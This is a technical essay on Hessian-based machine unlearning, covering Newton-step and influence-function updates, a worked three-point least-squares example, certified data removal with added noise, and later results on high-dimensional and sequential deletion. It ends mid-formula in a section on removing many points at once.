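# Hessian-based unlearning and influence estimates as models of how parameters interact

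## How a Hessian represents interactions between parameters

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of chosen training examples from a trained model. It may be needed because data-protection laws such as the European GDPR give people a right to demand the deletion of their personal data, or because some of the examples turn out to be noisy or malicious. The obvious solution is to retrain the model from scratch without those examples, but this takes a great deal of computation for a large model, so unlearning methods are designed to reach the same result with less.

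A model's parameters, written together as a vector θ, are the numbers that training adjusts to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs fit the data. The full data, D, consists of the forget set, F, which contains the examples whose effect should be removed, and the retained set, R, which contains the rest. Unlearning is usually judged against the retrained model, the one that training on R alone would produce. For example, in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask that an unlearned model approximate the retrained model's performance on both F and R.

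Second-order methods use the shape of the loss around the model's current parameters to estimate the parameters that retraining would produce. The estimate has to cover all the parameters at once, because changing one usually alters the best value of the others. The Hessian is the matrix that describes these interactions.

### Slopes, curvature and coupling

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases while the others stay fixed. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes when parameter j moves. The diagonal entries give the curvature along single parameters, and each off-diagonal entry gives the coupling between two different parameters. If the coupling is zero and the curvature stays constant, moving the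 first parameter doesn't change the slope along the second. If the coupling isn't zero, a good setting of the second parameter stops being good once the first has moved.

Multiplying the Hessian by a small step in the parameters gives the resulting change in all the slopes. Unlearning requires the reverse calculation, which uses the inverse Hessian to find the joint movement of the parameters that would cancel a given set of slopes.

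Every Hessian also has a set of perpendicular directions along which it acts as multiplication by a number, called an eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue equals the curvature of the loss in its direction. A zero eigenvalue means the direction is flat to second order, and a negative one means the loss curves downwards. The inverse Hessian divides by the eigenvalues, so a modest slope along a nearly flat direction produces a very long step.

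### The Newton step and the influence function

Let L_D be the loss summed over the full data D, and let L_R and L_F be the sums over the retained set R and the forget set F, so that L_D = L_R + L_F. The gradients g and Hessians H, all evaluated at the trained parameters θ*, take the same subscripts and add up in the same way. If θ* is a stationary point of L_D, then g_D = 0, so after F is removed, the retained loss has gradient g_R = −g_F.

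The local quadratic approximation is the second-order Taylor expansion of the retained loss for a step δ away from θ*:

L_R(θ* + δ) ≈ L_R(θ*) + g_Rᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_Rδ

The slope of the right-hand side with respect to δ is g_R + H_Rδ. Setting it to zero and substituting −g_F for g_R gives δ = H_R⁻¹g_F, and so the Newton-step update is

θ* + H_R⁻¹g_F

It is named after Newton's method in optimisation, which moves to the stationary point of the current quadratic approximation and repeats from there if necessary.

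The influence function starts from a different thought. Instead of deleting F outright, give each of its examples the weight 1 − t and let t grow from 0 to 1. The minimiser θ(t) then satisfies

g_D(θ(t)) − t·g_F(θ(t)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 0 leaves H_Dθ′(0) − g_F = 0, so the parameters set off with velocity H_D⁻¹g_F. If they kept that velocity until the weight reached zero, they would arrive at the influence-function update:

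θ* + H_D⁻¹g_F

The influence and Newton-step formulas differ only in whether the forget set's own curvature stays in the matrix. The influence formula keeps it, so one inverse works for every possible forget set, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that influence on a test prediction or test loss is also additive, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members.

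The idea is much older than unlearning and comes from robust statistics, which studies how far an estimate depends on individual observations or on small departures from its assumptions. The jackknife, a standard method in that field, omits one observation at a time and recomputes the estimate. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, instead reduces the observation's weight slightly and takes the limit. For estimates defined by an equation, this gives the one-parameter form of the formula above. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposes a measure of each data point's contribution to a least-squares fit, and *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) is a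 book on the subject. Machine learning made little use of these methods until *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to trace a model's predictions back to training examples and to find mislabelled ones, and unlearning uses the same calculation to edit the model.

### Three data points and two parameters

A case small enough to work by hand shows what the matrices do. Take least squares, with the loss ½(θ·x − y)² for each point, and three points:

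- a = (1, 0), with target y = 3
- b = (1, 1), with target y = 0
- c = (0, 1), with target y = 0

Point a involves only the first parameter, θ₁, point c only the second, θ₂, and point b their sum. The total loss is ½(θ₁ − 3)² + ½(θ₁ + θ₂)² + ½θ₂², and its slopes are zero when 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 and θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 0. The trained parameters are therefore (2, −1). θ₂ is negative only because θ₁ is positive. With θ₁ at 2, a negative θ₂ brings the prediction for b closer to its target but worsens the fit on c.

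We now remove a, whose gradient at the trained parameters, (−1, 0), is nonzero only for the first parameter. The Hessian of the full data has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Removing a subtracts 1 from the top-left entry, which leaves H_R with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The off-diagonal 1 that couples the two parameters comes entirely from b.

Retraining on b and c gives (0, 0), which fits both perfectly. The inverse of H_R has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and multiplying it by (−1, 0) gives a Newton step of (−2, 1). This step moves the parameters from (2, −1) to (0, 0), the same result as retraining. The second parameter changes by 1 even though the removed point's loss had no slope along it.

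The influence function uses the inverse of H_D, whose rows are (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Its step is (−2/3, 1/3), which moves the parameters to (4/3, −2/3). A third option ignores the coupling between parameters and keeps only the diagonal entries of H_R, 1 and 2. Its step is (−1, 0), which moves the parameters to (1, −1).

The table compares the outcomes. The gradient residual is the slope of the loss on the retained data after an update, and it is zero at an exact minimum.

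| Method | Parameters | Retained loss | Gradient residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | (2, −1) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Retraining on b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Newton step with H_R | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Influence function with H_D | (4/3, −2/3) | 4/9 | (2/3, 0) |
| Newton step, diagonal of H_R only | (1, −1) | 1/2 | (0, −1) |

The diagonal step halves the retained loss, but the residual gradient is as long as the gradient before any update. The step removes the slope along θ₁ but creates one along θ₂, because moving θ₁ by −1 changes the slope along θ₂ by −1 times the coupling. A single diagonal step can't move θ₂, since the initial gradient is zero in that coordinate and multiplying by a diagonal matrix keeps it zero. A second diagonal step, with the gradient recomputed, would start to move θ₂.

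The influence function makes a different error. It moves both parameters in the right proportion, but only a third of the distance. When point a has weight 1 − t, the best parameters are (2, −1) multiplied by 3(1 − t)/(3 − 2t). At half weight that factor is 3/4, so the parameters have moved only a quarter of the way. They move faster as a loses weight, because a supplied half of the curvature along θ₁. The influence function extrapolates from the initial rate of change, so it misses this acceleration. Statisticians measure this effect of a point on its own fit by its leverage, which matters more when many points are removed at once.

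### Signs, averages and names

Papers give these formulas with different signs, often because they define influence differently. Koh and Liang define it as the effect of adding weight to a training example, which gives −H⁻¹ times the example's gradient. Removing the example changes its weight by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the two minus signs cancel. Koh and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, so their formula has no minus sign, and they note that statisticians usually use the opposite convention. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a paper on language processing, reverses the sign of the effect on the loss, so that a positive score marks a training example whose removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep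 Learning Are Fragile*, adopt Koh and Liang's definition but give the effect of removal on a test loss as plus the influence divided by n, where the definition implies minus. This appears to be a mistake. It would change only the sign of a correlation, not its strength, but editing parameters with the wrong sign would move them in the wrong direction.

The factor 1/n appears because Koh and Liang average the Hessian over the examples but leave the removed example's gradient undivided. It disappears if the losses are summed. Bui and colleagues average both the Hessian and the gradient over the retained set, so the factor cancels. Scaling errors become easier to make when the gradient and Hessian are averaged over different sets. If ḡ_F is the average gradient over n_F forgotten examples, and the Hessians are averages as well, the Newton step becomes (n_F/n_R)·H̄_R⁻¹ḡ_F and the influence step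 (n_F/n)·H̄_D⁻¹ḡ_F.

If the loss includes a penalty on the size of the parameters, the method must also specify whether removing a point changes that penalty. Koh and colleagues keep a fixed penalty outside the sum over examples, so it stays in the loss whichever points are removed. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) scales the penalty with the number of examples. Removing a point then also removes its share of the penalty, which adds a term proportional to the parameters to the gradient in the update.

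The names of the two updates are confusing. Guo and colleagues use the Hessian of the retained set, which makes their method a Newton step, but note that the update is also called the influence function. Koh and colleagues use both matrices and keep the names separate. Separate names are better, since in the example above one update was exact and the other covered a third of the distance.

### Working without the whole matrix

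The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, so a million parameters give a trillion entries. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples, which is too many for large networks. Both updates need only the product of an inverse Hessian and a gradient, which software can approximate from Hessian-vector products without forming the full matrix.

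A Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. A program can compute it by taking the inner product of the gradient with v and differentiating the result. This accounts for all the couplings between parameters without writing out H. Koh and Liang, who credit the technique to a 1994 paper by Pearlmutter, report that for one example it takes about as long as computing a gradient. In the three-point case, multiplying H_D by (1, 0) gives (2, 1), so moving the first parameter changes both slopes.

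When H has only positive eigenvalues, H⁻¹v is the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. The conjugate gradient method can find this vector using only products Ht. An exact answer takes p iterations, but far fewer often give a good approximation.

The other method that Koh and Liang describe takes less computation per round. It starts with u = v and repeatedly replaces u with v + u − H_iu, where H_i is the Hessian of one randomly drawn example. If the full H were used instead of H_i, u would stop changing only when Hu = v, which is the desired answer. The loss has to be scaled so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, each round multiplies the expected error by 1 − λ, so nearly flat directions converge slowly. Koh and Liang tested the method on a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The average of ten runs of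 5,000 rounds accurately predicted how removing a single image would change a test loss, using fewer draws in total than there were images.

### What has to hold for the prediction to be right

The derivations used three assumptions, all of which the example satisfies. Larger models put each of them in doubt.

The update H_R⁻¹g_F has to start from a stationary point, because it replaces g_R with −g_F, and the two are equal only when g_D is zero. Suppose training on the three points had stopped early, at (1.5, −1). The gradient of a is then (−1.5, 0), and the update leads to (−1.5, 0.5), well past the retrained model at (0, 0). A Newton step computed from the retained gradient, −H_R⁻¹g_R, still reaches (0, 0) from the same starting point. However, that step both removes a and finishes the training, so in a network that has not converged it is hard to tell how much of a predicted change comes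 from each.

The Newton step requires an invertible Hessian. If b is removed as well as a, only c remains, and it involves only the second parameter. H_R then has a zero eigenvalue along the first parameter, and every value of θ₁ fits the retained data equally well. H_R therefore has no inverse, and there is no unique retrained model to predict. Eigenvalues close to zero are nearly as harmful, because the inverse divides by them. The eigenvalues must also be positive for the quadratic to have a minimum. If one is negative, the Newton step moves toward a saddle point or a maximum. Bui and colleagues find that the Hessians of trained neural networks are rarely invertible and tend to have many eigenvalues at or near zero.

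Finally, the curvature has to stay nearly constant over the step. In least squares it is exactly constant, because the Hessian depends on the inputs and not on θ. Guo and colleagues therefore get a gradient residual of zero for least squares, and the Newton error bounded by Koh and colleagues is zero for any quadratic loss. In logistic regression, an example's curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so the Hessian changes when a step changes the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues write the residual of a Newton step as the step multiplied by the change in the Hessian between θ* and a point along the step. The residual is small if the step is short or the Hessian changes slowly.

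The influence function also requires the forget set to contribute little curvature. The three-point example met the other three assumptions exactly, but the influence function's estimate was still two thirds too small.

### Predicting the retrained model and explaining the change

A quadratic model of the loss can support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the model predicts the result of retraining, so taking the step puts the parameters where retraining would have put them. Anyone able to retrain can check this. The second is that the model explains the change, so the couplings in H_R are the reason the second parameter moved when a was removed.

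The second claim, unlike the first, depends on how the parameters are written down. In the example, θ₂ had to rise when θ₁ fell because b depends on their sum, which couples them in the Hessian. But the same model can be written with u = θ₁ + θ₂ and v = θ₂. The retained loss is then ½u² + ½v², and its Hessian has no coupling. The gradient of a becomes (−1, 1), which is nonzero in both coordinates, and even a purely diagonal Newton step reaches the retrained model. The predictions for every input are the same as before, so the prediction claim still holds, but the Hessian no longer shows one parameter moving the other.

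Couplings may still be useful as explanations, but an accurate prediction of the retrained parameters isn't enough to show that they are. This is especially true in a network, where single parameters seldom have a meaning as plain as θ₁ and θ₂ have here. The evidence on prediction has to come before the separate question of what would count as an explanation.

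## Certified removal of data from linear classifiers

Suppose a company removes someone's example from a classifier with a single Newton step instead of retraining. The updated model will usually differ slightly from the retrained model, and someone inspecting it might use that difference to infer that the example was once in the data. Guo and colleagues designed a method that prevents this for linear classifiers. It computes an upper bound on the Newton step's error, without retraining, and uses random noise to hide an error of that size.

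### What a certificate guarantees

The guarantee compares two probability distributions over models. Let A be a randomised training algorithm, and let M be a removal method that receives the trained model A(D), the full data D and the example x to remove. M performs ε-certified removal if

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

for every data set D, every example x in it and every set T of possible models. The numerator is the probability that removal ends with a model in T, and the denominator is the probability that retraining does. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, which full retraining achieves trivially. At ε = 0.1 no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other, and at ε = 1 the limit is a factor of about 2.7.

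A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, requires

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. Roughly, δ caps the probability that the limit on the ratio fails.

Both definitions are modelled on differential privacy, a property of training algorithms whose output distribution barely changes when any one example changes. If a model is differentially private, M can return it unchanged and still satisfy the removal guarantee. But differentially private training has to hide the influence of every example in advance, which usually reduces accuracy. Certified removal only has to hide the influence of the examples that someone asks to remove. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and compares new inputs with them. It isn't private, but deleting an example from its store removes that example completely.

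Updated parameters can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear regression in which example i has a 1 in feature i, zeros elsewhere and a target of i. If training starts from zero or includes weight decay, weight i is nonzero only when example i is in the data. Suppose a removal method shrinks the third weight from 3 to 0.001. Retraining would have given 0, so anyone who sees 0.001 knows that example 3 was there. Any nonzero error causes the same problem, so the retrained weight itself has to vary randomly by enough that 0.001 is no longer informative.

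### The error left by one Newton step

How much noise this takes depends on the gradient residual, which equals the Newton step multiplied by the change in the Hessian along it. To derive this, write s for the step H_R⁻¹g_F, and H̄ for the average of the retained-loss Hessian along the straight line from the trained parameters θ* to θ* + s. The retained gradient starts at −g_F and changes by H̄s. Since g_F = H_Rs, what remains is

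∇L_R(θ* + s) = −g_F + H̄s = (H̄ − H_R)s

In least squares H̄ equals H_R, so the residual is zero and the certificate holds with ε = 0 and no noise.

The proof by Guo and colleagues uses the Hessian at one intermediate point in place of the average. This step is valid for a function with a single output, but a gradient has many components, and each may need a different point. Using the average avoids this problem and halves the bound that follows.

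The coupling between two weights in a linear classifier has a simple form. For example, if the inputs are images and each weight belongs to a pixel, we multiply the two pixel values in each retained image, weight the product by the second derivative of that image's loss, and add up the results. Only these second derivatives change as the parameters move, so a limit on how fast they can change also limits the error of the whole Hessian.

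This gives the first theorem of Guo and colleagues. It assumes that no input vector is longer than 1, that no example's loss gradient is longer than C, and that the second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most γ. The training loss includes weight decay of strength λ per example. The argument then runs as follows:

- With n − 1 retained examples, the Hessian changes by at most γ(n − 1)‖s‖ along the step.
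- Weight decay keeps every eigenvalue of H_R at or above λ(n − 1), so the inverse can't lengthen a vector by more than a factor of 1/(λ(n − 1)).
- Because θ* is a minimum, its length is at most C/λ. The removed gradient, which includes the example's share of the penalty, is therefore no longer than 2C.

The step is thus at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)) long, and multiplying it by the largest possible change in the Hessian gives

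‖∇L_R(θ* + s)‖ ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1))

For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues take C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With 100,000 retained examples, the bound on the length of the residual is 0.1 at λ = 0.01 and 10 at λ = 0.001. The second bound is useless because the residual before any update is the removed gradient, whose length can't exceed 2. The theorem therefore allows the Newton step to leave a residual five times as large as the largest possible without an update. Nothing suggests that the step is really that bad. The bound covers the worst possible data set, and when weight decay is weak, the loss on that data set can be very flat in some direction.

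A second bound, γ‖X‖·‖s‖·‖Xs‖, uses the actual data. Here X is the matrix of retained inputs, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can lengthen a vector. The company can compute this bound from the retained data and the step it has just taken. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) applies a similar idea to later Newton methods, with noise that depends on the curvature of the retained set instead of the worst case.

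### Hiding the residual with noise

Even a tiny residual can reveal information about a removed example, because its direction depends on that example. Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random linear term, bᵀθ, to the training loss. The company draws the secret vector b once, before training.

With this term in the loss, retraining stops where ∇L_R(θ) = −b, and the Newton update stops where ∇L_R(θ) = −(b − u), where u is the gradient residual. The updated model is exactly the one that retraining would have produced with the random vector b − u instead of b. Weight decay makes the minimum unique, so each possible model corresponds to one random vector. If the probability density of the noise changes by a factor of at most e^ε over a distance of ‖u‖, an observer who sees the model learns very little about whether it came from the Newton update or from retraining.

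The proof combines the distributions of b and u as though they were independent, but u depends on b through the trained parameters. The later methods described below avoid this problem by adding fresh noise to the finished parameters.

Guo and colleagues give two choices of noise. One has a density that falls off exponentially with the length of b and gives ε-certified removal. The other is Gaussian and gives (ε, δ)-certified removal. If each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the Gaussian noise can hide a residual of length up to σε/c, where δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4.

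The removal budget is σε/c. Each removal adds its data-dependent bound to a running total, and when the total would exceed the budget, the company retrains on the remaining data with new noise. A larger σ allows more removals but moves the model further from its best fit. If each removal added the worst-case figure of 0.1, then 100 removals with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would need a σ of about 44.

When examples are removed one at a time, the residuals add up. After one update, the parameters exactly minimize a loss with a small added linear term, and the next Newton step adds its own residual to that term. Removing m examples in one batch takes less computation because it needs only one new Hessian and one inversion, but the worst-case bound on the residual then grows with m². For ten examples, the bound is about 100 times that of a single removal if they are removed together, and about 10 times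 if they are removed one by one with the Hessian recomputed each time.

### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four data sets. The table gives the time for one removal and the time to train from scratch.

| Data | Input to the linear model | One removal | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten 3s against 8s | Pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN, photographs of scenes | Features from a public image network | 0.48 s | 124 s |
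| SST, film reviews | Features from a public language model | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN, house numbers | Features from a differentially private network | 0.27 s | over 1.5 hours |

On MNIST, stronger weight decay and more noise each allowed more removals before retraining but lowered test accuracy. The worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent ones, so a company relying on the theorem alone would have to retrain far sooner. The data-dependent bounds were also well above the true residual. Much of the noise therefore covers errors that don't occur in the Newton step, and a tighter analysis could reduce the noise without changing the update.

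The length of the step varied greatly between digits. The ten longest steps came from removing oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the ten shortest from removing typical ones. Removing an unusual example uses more of the budget because the model has adjusted more of its parameters to fit it. Removal therefore uses the most budget for people with unusual data, who may have the most to lose from being identified. Removing a group can cause similar problems even if its members are ordinary. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that Newton-based guarantees weaken when the forget set isn't a random sample, because the retained data then follow a different distribution from the full data.

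The LSUN experiment was much larger, with a million photographs in ten classes. An ordinary linear model reached 88.6% accuracy. A version with enough noise and weight decay to support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 reached 83.3%. Each removal was over 250 times faster than retraining, but training the model to support removals lowers its accuracy by about five points even if no one requests one.

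Guo and colleagues had no public features to use for the SVHN experiment, so they trained a small differentially private network on the house numbers, then trained a linear model that supports data removal on the network's features. The total ε is the sum of the network's and the linear model's. At ε ≈ 0.1, with support for ten removals, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained privately from end to end. The combined method does better partly because its final layer needs much less noise and can correct for some of the noise in the features.

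Three of the four experiments use a deep network, but none removes data from it, and the certificate covers only the last linear layer. In the LSUN experiment, the certificate depends on the assumption that nobody will ask to remove the data used to train the feature extractor, even though that data included a billion Instagram images. In the SVHN experiment, differential privacy protects the features before anyone requests a removal. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses among the open problems.

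### Performance on new data

A small gradient on the retained data doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, illustrate this by estimating the average of coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. If the program has stored the average, it can subtract the removed values and rescale, which gives exactly the retrained answer. But if everyone who asks for removal has a 1, this exact unlearning makes the model worse, because the estimate falls even though the coin hasn't changed.

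They therefore measure deletion capacity, the largest number of examples a method can remove while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. With n examples and p parameters, their Newton-based method can remove on the order of n/p^(1/4) examples, while methods based on differential privacy can remove about n/√p. With 10,000 parameters, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later determined the exact limits for the privacy-based methods.

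Sekhari and colleagues also change the certificate so that it compares two outputs of the same unlearning algorithm, one from the original model with a real deletion request and one from a retrained model with an empty request. The company can therefore add noise when it handles a request, and the original model needs none. But the reference is then a noisy version of the retrained model.

Their algorithm has no access to the retained examples, but it does need stored statistics, whose size doesn't grow with n. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different data sets can produce the same trained model yet require very different models after the same removal. This can happen even when the model is a simple average. If three numbers have an average of 2 and one of them is 5, removing the 5 leaves an average of 0.5. With ten numbers,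 the same removal leaves an average of about 1.67. The model and the forgotten example are the same in both cases, but the number of examples differs, and for this loss that number is the Hessian.

In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) ask how much accuracy any method must give up. They find that retraining after removing m of n examples has an excess loss on new data of order 1/n + (m/n)². The Newton method of Sekhari and colleagues adds a term of order p²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) when δ = 0. This term is no larger than (m/n)² as long as pm is below about εn. With a million examples, 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, that allows about 1,000 removals. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) had already claimed a deletion capacity that doesn't depend on p, for a method based on gradient descent.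 Regehr and colleagues found an error in its accuracy analysis, but their corrected rate still matches retraining's and doesn't depend on p.

They also prove that no method can do much better than retraining until ε is about as large as p. Beyond that point, the best method becomes far more accurate than retraining, but with high probability it does so by returning a model close to the original one, trained on all the data. A company can therefore meet a certificate with ε well above the number of parameters while leaving the forgotten examples' influence almost entirely in place.

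### When parameters are as numerous as examples

The results so far work best when examples greatly outnumber parameters. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, explain what goes wrong when the number of parameters p grows in proportion to the number of examples n. The earlier theory requires each example's loss, including its share of the penalty, to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. In ridge regression (least squares with weight decay), a fixed total penalty spread over n examples gives each one a curvature of only 2λ/n in its flattest directions, which goes to zero as n grows. The bound of Guo and colleagues has the same problem, because if the total penalty stays fixed, their λ shrinks like 1/n and the bound grows in proportion to n.

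Two papers with several authors in common replace those assumptions and disagree about whether one Newton step is enough. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, find that removing even a single example takes two steps, while Pandey and colleagues find that one is enough. Both papers study regularised models with a linear predictor, require the guarantee to hold for all but a small fraction of data sets, and measure accuracy by how much the loss on a new example differs between the unlearned and the retrained model.

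The two papers define indistinguishability differently. Zou and colleagues keep the strict limit on the ratio of probabilities, with no δ, and meet it by adding noise whose density falls off exponentially with the length of the noise vector. Pandey and colleagues require that telling an unlearned model from a retrained one be at least as hard for an adversary as telling a standard normal distribution from one shifted by ε. Gaussian noise meets this requirement but can't meet the strict limit, because the ratio of a normal density to a shifted copy of itself has no upper bound in the tails.

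If the Newton step ends within a distance r of the retrained parameters, then for a model with p parameters the exponential noise has a typical length of about pr/ε, and the Gaussian noise about √p·r/ε. With 10,000 parameters, the exponential noise is 100 times longer. After one step, r is small enough for the Gaussian noise to do little harm, but the exponential noise still overwhelms the model, so Zou and colleagues need a second step to reduce r further.

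The papers' findings about the accuracy of a Newton step are therefore consistent. Pandey and colleagues argue that the strict definition requires too much noise, which is a fair criticism if a tiny probability of a revealing outcome is acceptable. A company that wants the strict guarantee can still get it by taking one more step. Both results also limit the batch size m. The one-step result requires m to grow more slowly than about n^(1/4), while Zou and colleagues allow anything slower than n^(1/3) but may need more steps as m grows.

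### Errors over successive deletions

In practice, deletion requests arrive one after another, and each update may inherit errors from the one before. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), an early paper on gradient-based methods, calls an unlearning procedure strong if its accuracy doesn't deteriorate as the sequence of requests gets longer. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, study Newton updates with p proportional to n and points deleted one at a time, possibly until a fixed fraction of the data is gone. They use the (ε, δ) criterion with Gaussian noise.

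The number of Newton steps per deletion depends on where each update starts and what the certificate covers. An update can start from noise-free parameters that the company keeps private or, if the company has to discard those, from the noisy model it released. The certificate can cover each released model separately or the whole sequence, which matters because an observer can combine many releases.

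| Next update starts from | Each release certified separately | Whole sequence certified |
|---|---|---|
| Private, noise-free parameters | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Released, noisy parameters | 2 steps | 3 steps |

The top left result supports the explanation above for the disagreement over one step or two, because one step is enough again once the definition allows a small δ. Certifying the whole sequence needs more noise, and a further step makes the error small enough to keep that noise tolerable. Starting from a noisy model requires another step because the update has to both undo the old noise and remove the new example. Shang and colleagues prove that these step counts can't be lower in the worst case for their noise levels and error tolerances. The theorems assume Gaussian inputs, fewer parameters than examples and an order of deletion that doesn't depend on the data.

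In one simulation, logistic regression with 1,200 examples and 300 parameters went through 300 deletions from noisy starting points, with a certificate covering the whole sequence. At the last deletion, the starting model's distance from the retrained model averaged about 3,300 times the permitted error. The first Newton step reduced this to 139 times, and the accepted model was at 0.03 times. The later steps mostly took place where the quadratic approximation is very good. In a separate test on data with very uneven curvature, 14 of 3,000 deletions still needed extra optimisation after the maximum number of steps. Two versions of gradient descent required over 100 times as much arithmetic as the Newton updates when the certificate covered the whole sequence.

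Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, avoid passing errors from one release to the next by answering each request with one Newton step from the original model, using all the deletions so far. The errors of successive releases are then closely related, so less noise is needed. If every release gets fresh, independent noise, certifying a sequence of up to M deletions requires a variance larger by a factor of order M than a single release needs. Kuang and Xia instead keep the previous noise and add a small increment to it, so the noise follows a random walk. An observer who has seen one release then learns only from the change in the error since that release. These changes add up to the final error, so the total noise can stay at about the level for a single release.

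Their analysis holds the number of parameters fixed, so it doesn't cover the case where p grows with n. It does cover requests from people who decide what to delete after seeing earlier releases, a case Shang and colleagues leave for future work. If a request would take the total past M, the company retrains from scratch.

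## Removing many points at once from convex models

The certificates above concern the error of the Newton step. The influence function usually has a larger error, especially when many examples are removed together, because it omits interactions between the removed examples. Each removal takes some curvature out of the Hessian and so changes how far the parameters move when the next example is removed. The influence function does account for interactions between parameters, which occur through the Hessian, as in the three-point example. Below, k is the number of removed examples and d is the number of parameters.

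### Leverage and the single-point correction

For linear regression, the error has an exact formula. An example with input x and target y contributes the matrix xxᵀ to the Hessian. Its gradient is rx, where r = θ*·x − y is the model's prediction error on the example. Removing it leaves H_R = H_D − xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

H_R⁻¹ = H_D⁻¹ + H_D⁻¹xxᵀH_D⁻¹ / (1 − h), where h = xᵀH_D⁻¹x

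Multiplying both sides by rx turns the last term into the influence step times h/(1 − h). Adding the two terms gives

H_R⁻¹g_F = H_D⁻¹g_F / (1 − h)

The Newton step is therefore the influence step divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Leverage is how much the model's prediction for the example rises when the example's target rises by 1, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the three-point example, point a has a leverage of 2/3, so the influence function predicts a third of the true change.

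Without weight decay, the leverages of all the examples add up to d, so the average leverage is d/n. The influence function therefore underestimates the effect of a typical example by about 1% when there are 100 times as many examples as parameters, and by about half when there are only twice as many.

An outlier can have a leverage close to 1 even in a large data set. In *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2021) prove that as one example's input and target grow in proportion, the influence step for removing it shrinks to zero, while the true change approaches a finite limit. They also ran linear regressions with 1,500 parameters and 15,000 examples, and measured how much of the distance to the retrained model remained after an influence update. For ordinary examples, 14% remained after removing 100 and 16% after removing 50, not far from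 the average leverage of 0.1. After removing five, 38% remained, more than leverage alone would suggest. When the removed examples were ten times as large as the others, at least 90% remained.

An update can also bring the parameters close to the retrained ones overall but fail to remove a specific feature learned from the deleted examples. Izzo and colleagues tested this by adding a feature that was zero except in the examples to be removed, where it was perfectly correlated with the label. With any weight decay, retraining sets the weight on that feature to zero, so any weight left after unlearning reveals that the model was trained on the forget set, as in the linear regression of Guo and colleagues. The Newton step also sets the weight to zero, because without those examples, weight decay is the only source of curvature along it. The influence function still includes the removed examples'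 curvature, so it takes a much shorter step. In logistic regressions with 5,000 examples and 1,000 parameters, a median of 77% to 85% of the weight remained after the influence update. On a set of Yelp reviews, the influence function came closer to the retrained parameters overall than the method Izzo and colleagues proposed, but it failed to remove the extra feature.

### Interactions between removed examples

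Correcting each example by its own leverage isn't enough when several are removed together. In the three-point example, this correction exactly predicts that removing a alone moves the parameters from (2, −1) to (0, 0), and that removing b alone moves them to (3, 0). Each removal raises θ₂ by 1, so adding the two steps predicts that removing both points raises θ₂ to 1. But the best θ₂ for c, the only remaining point, is still 0, and a value of 1 fits c just as badly as the original −1 did.

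For linear regression, the correct joint step is

H_D⁻¹X_Fᵀ(I − K)⁻¹r

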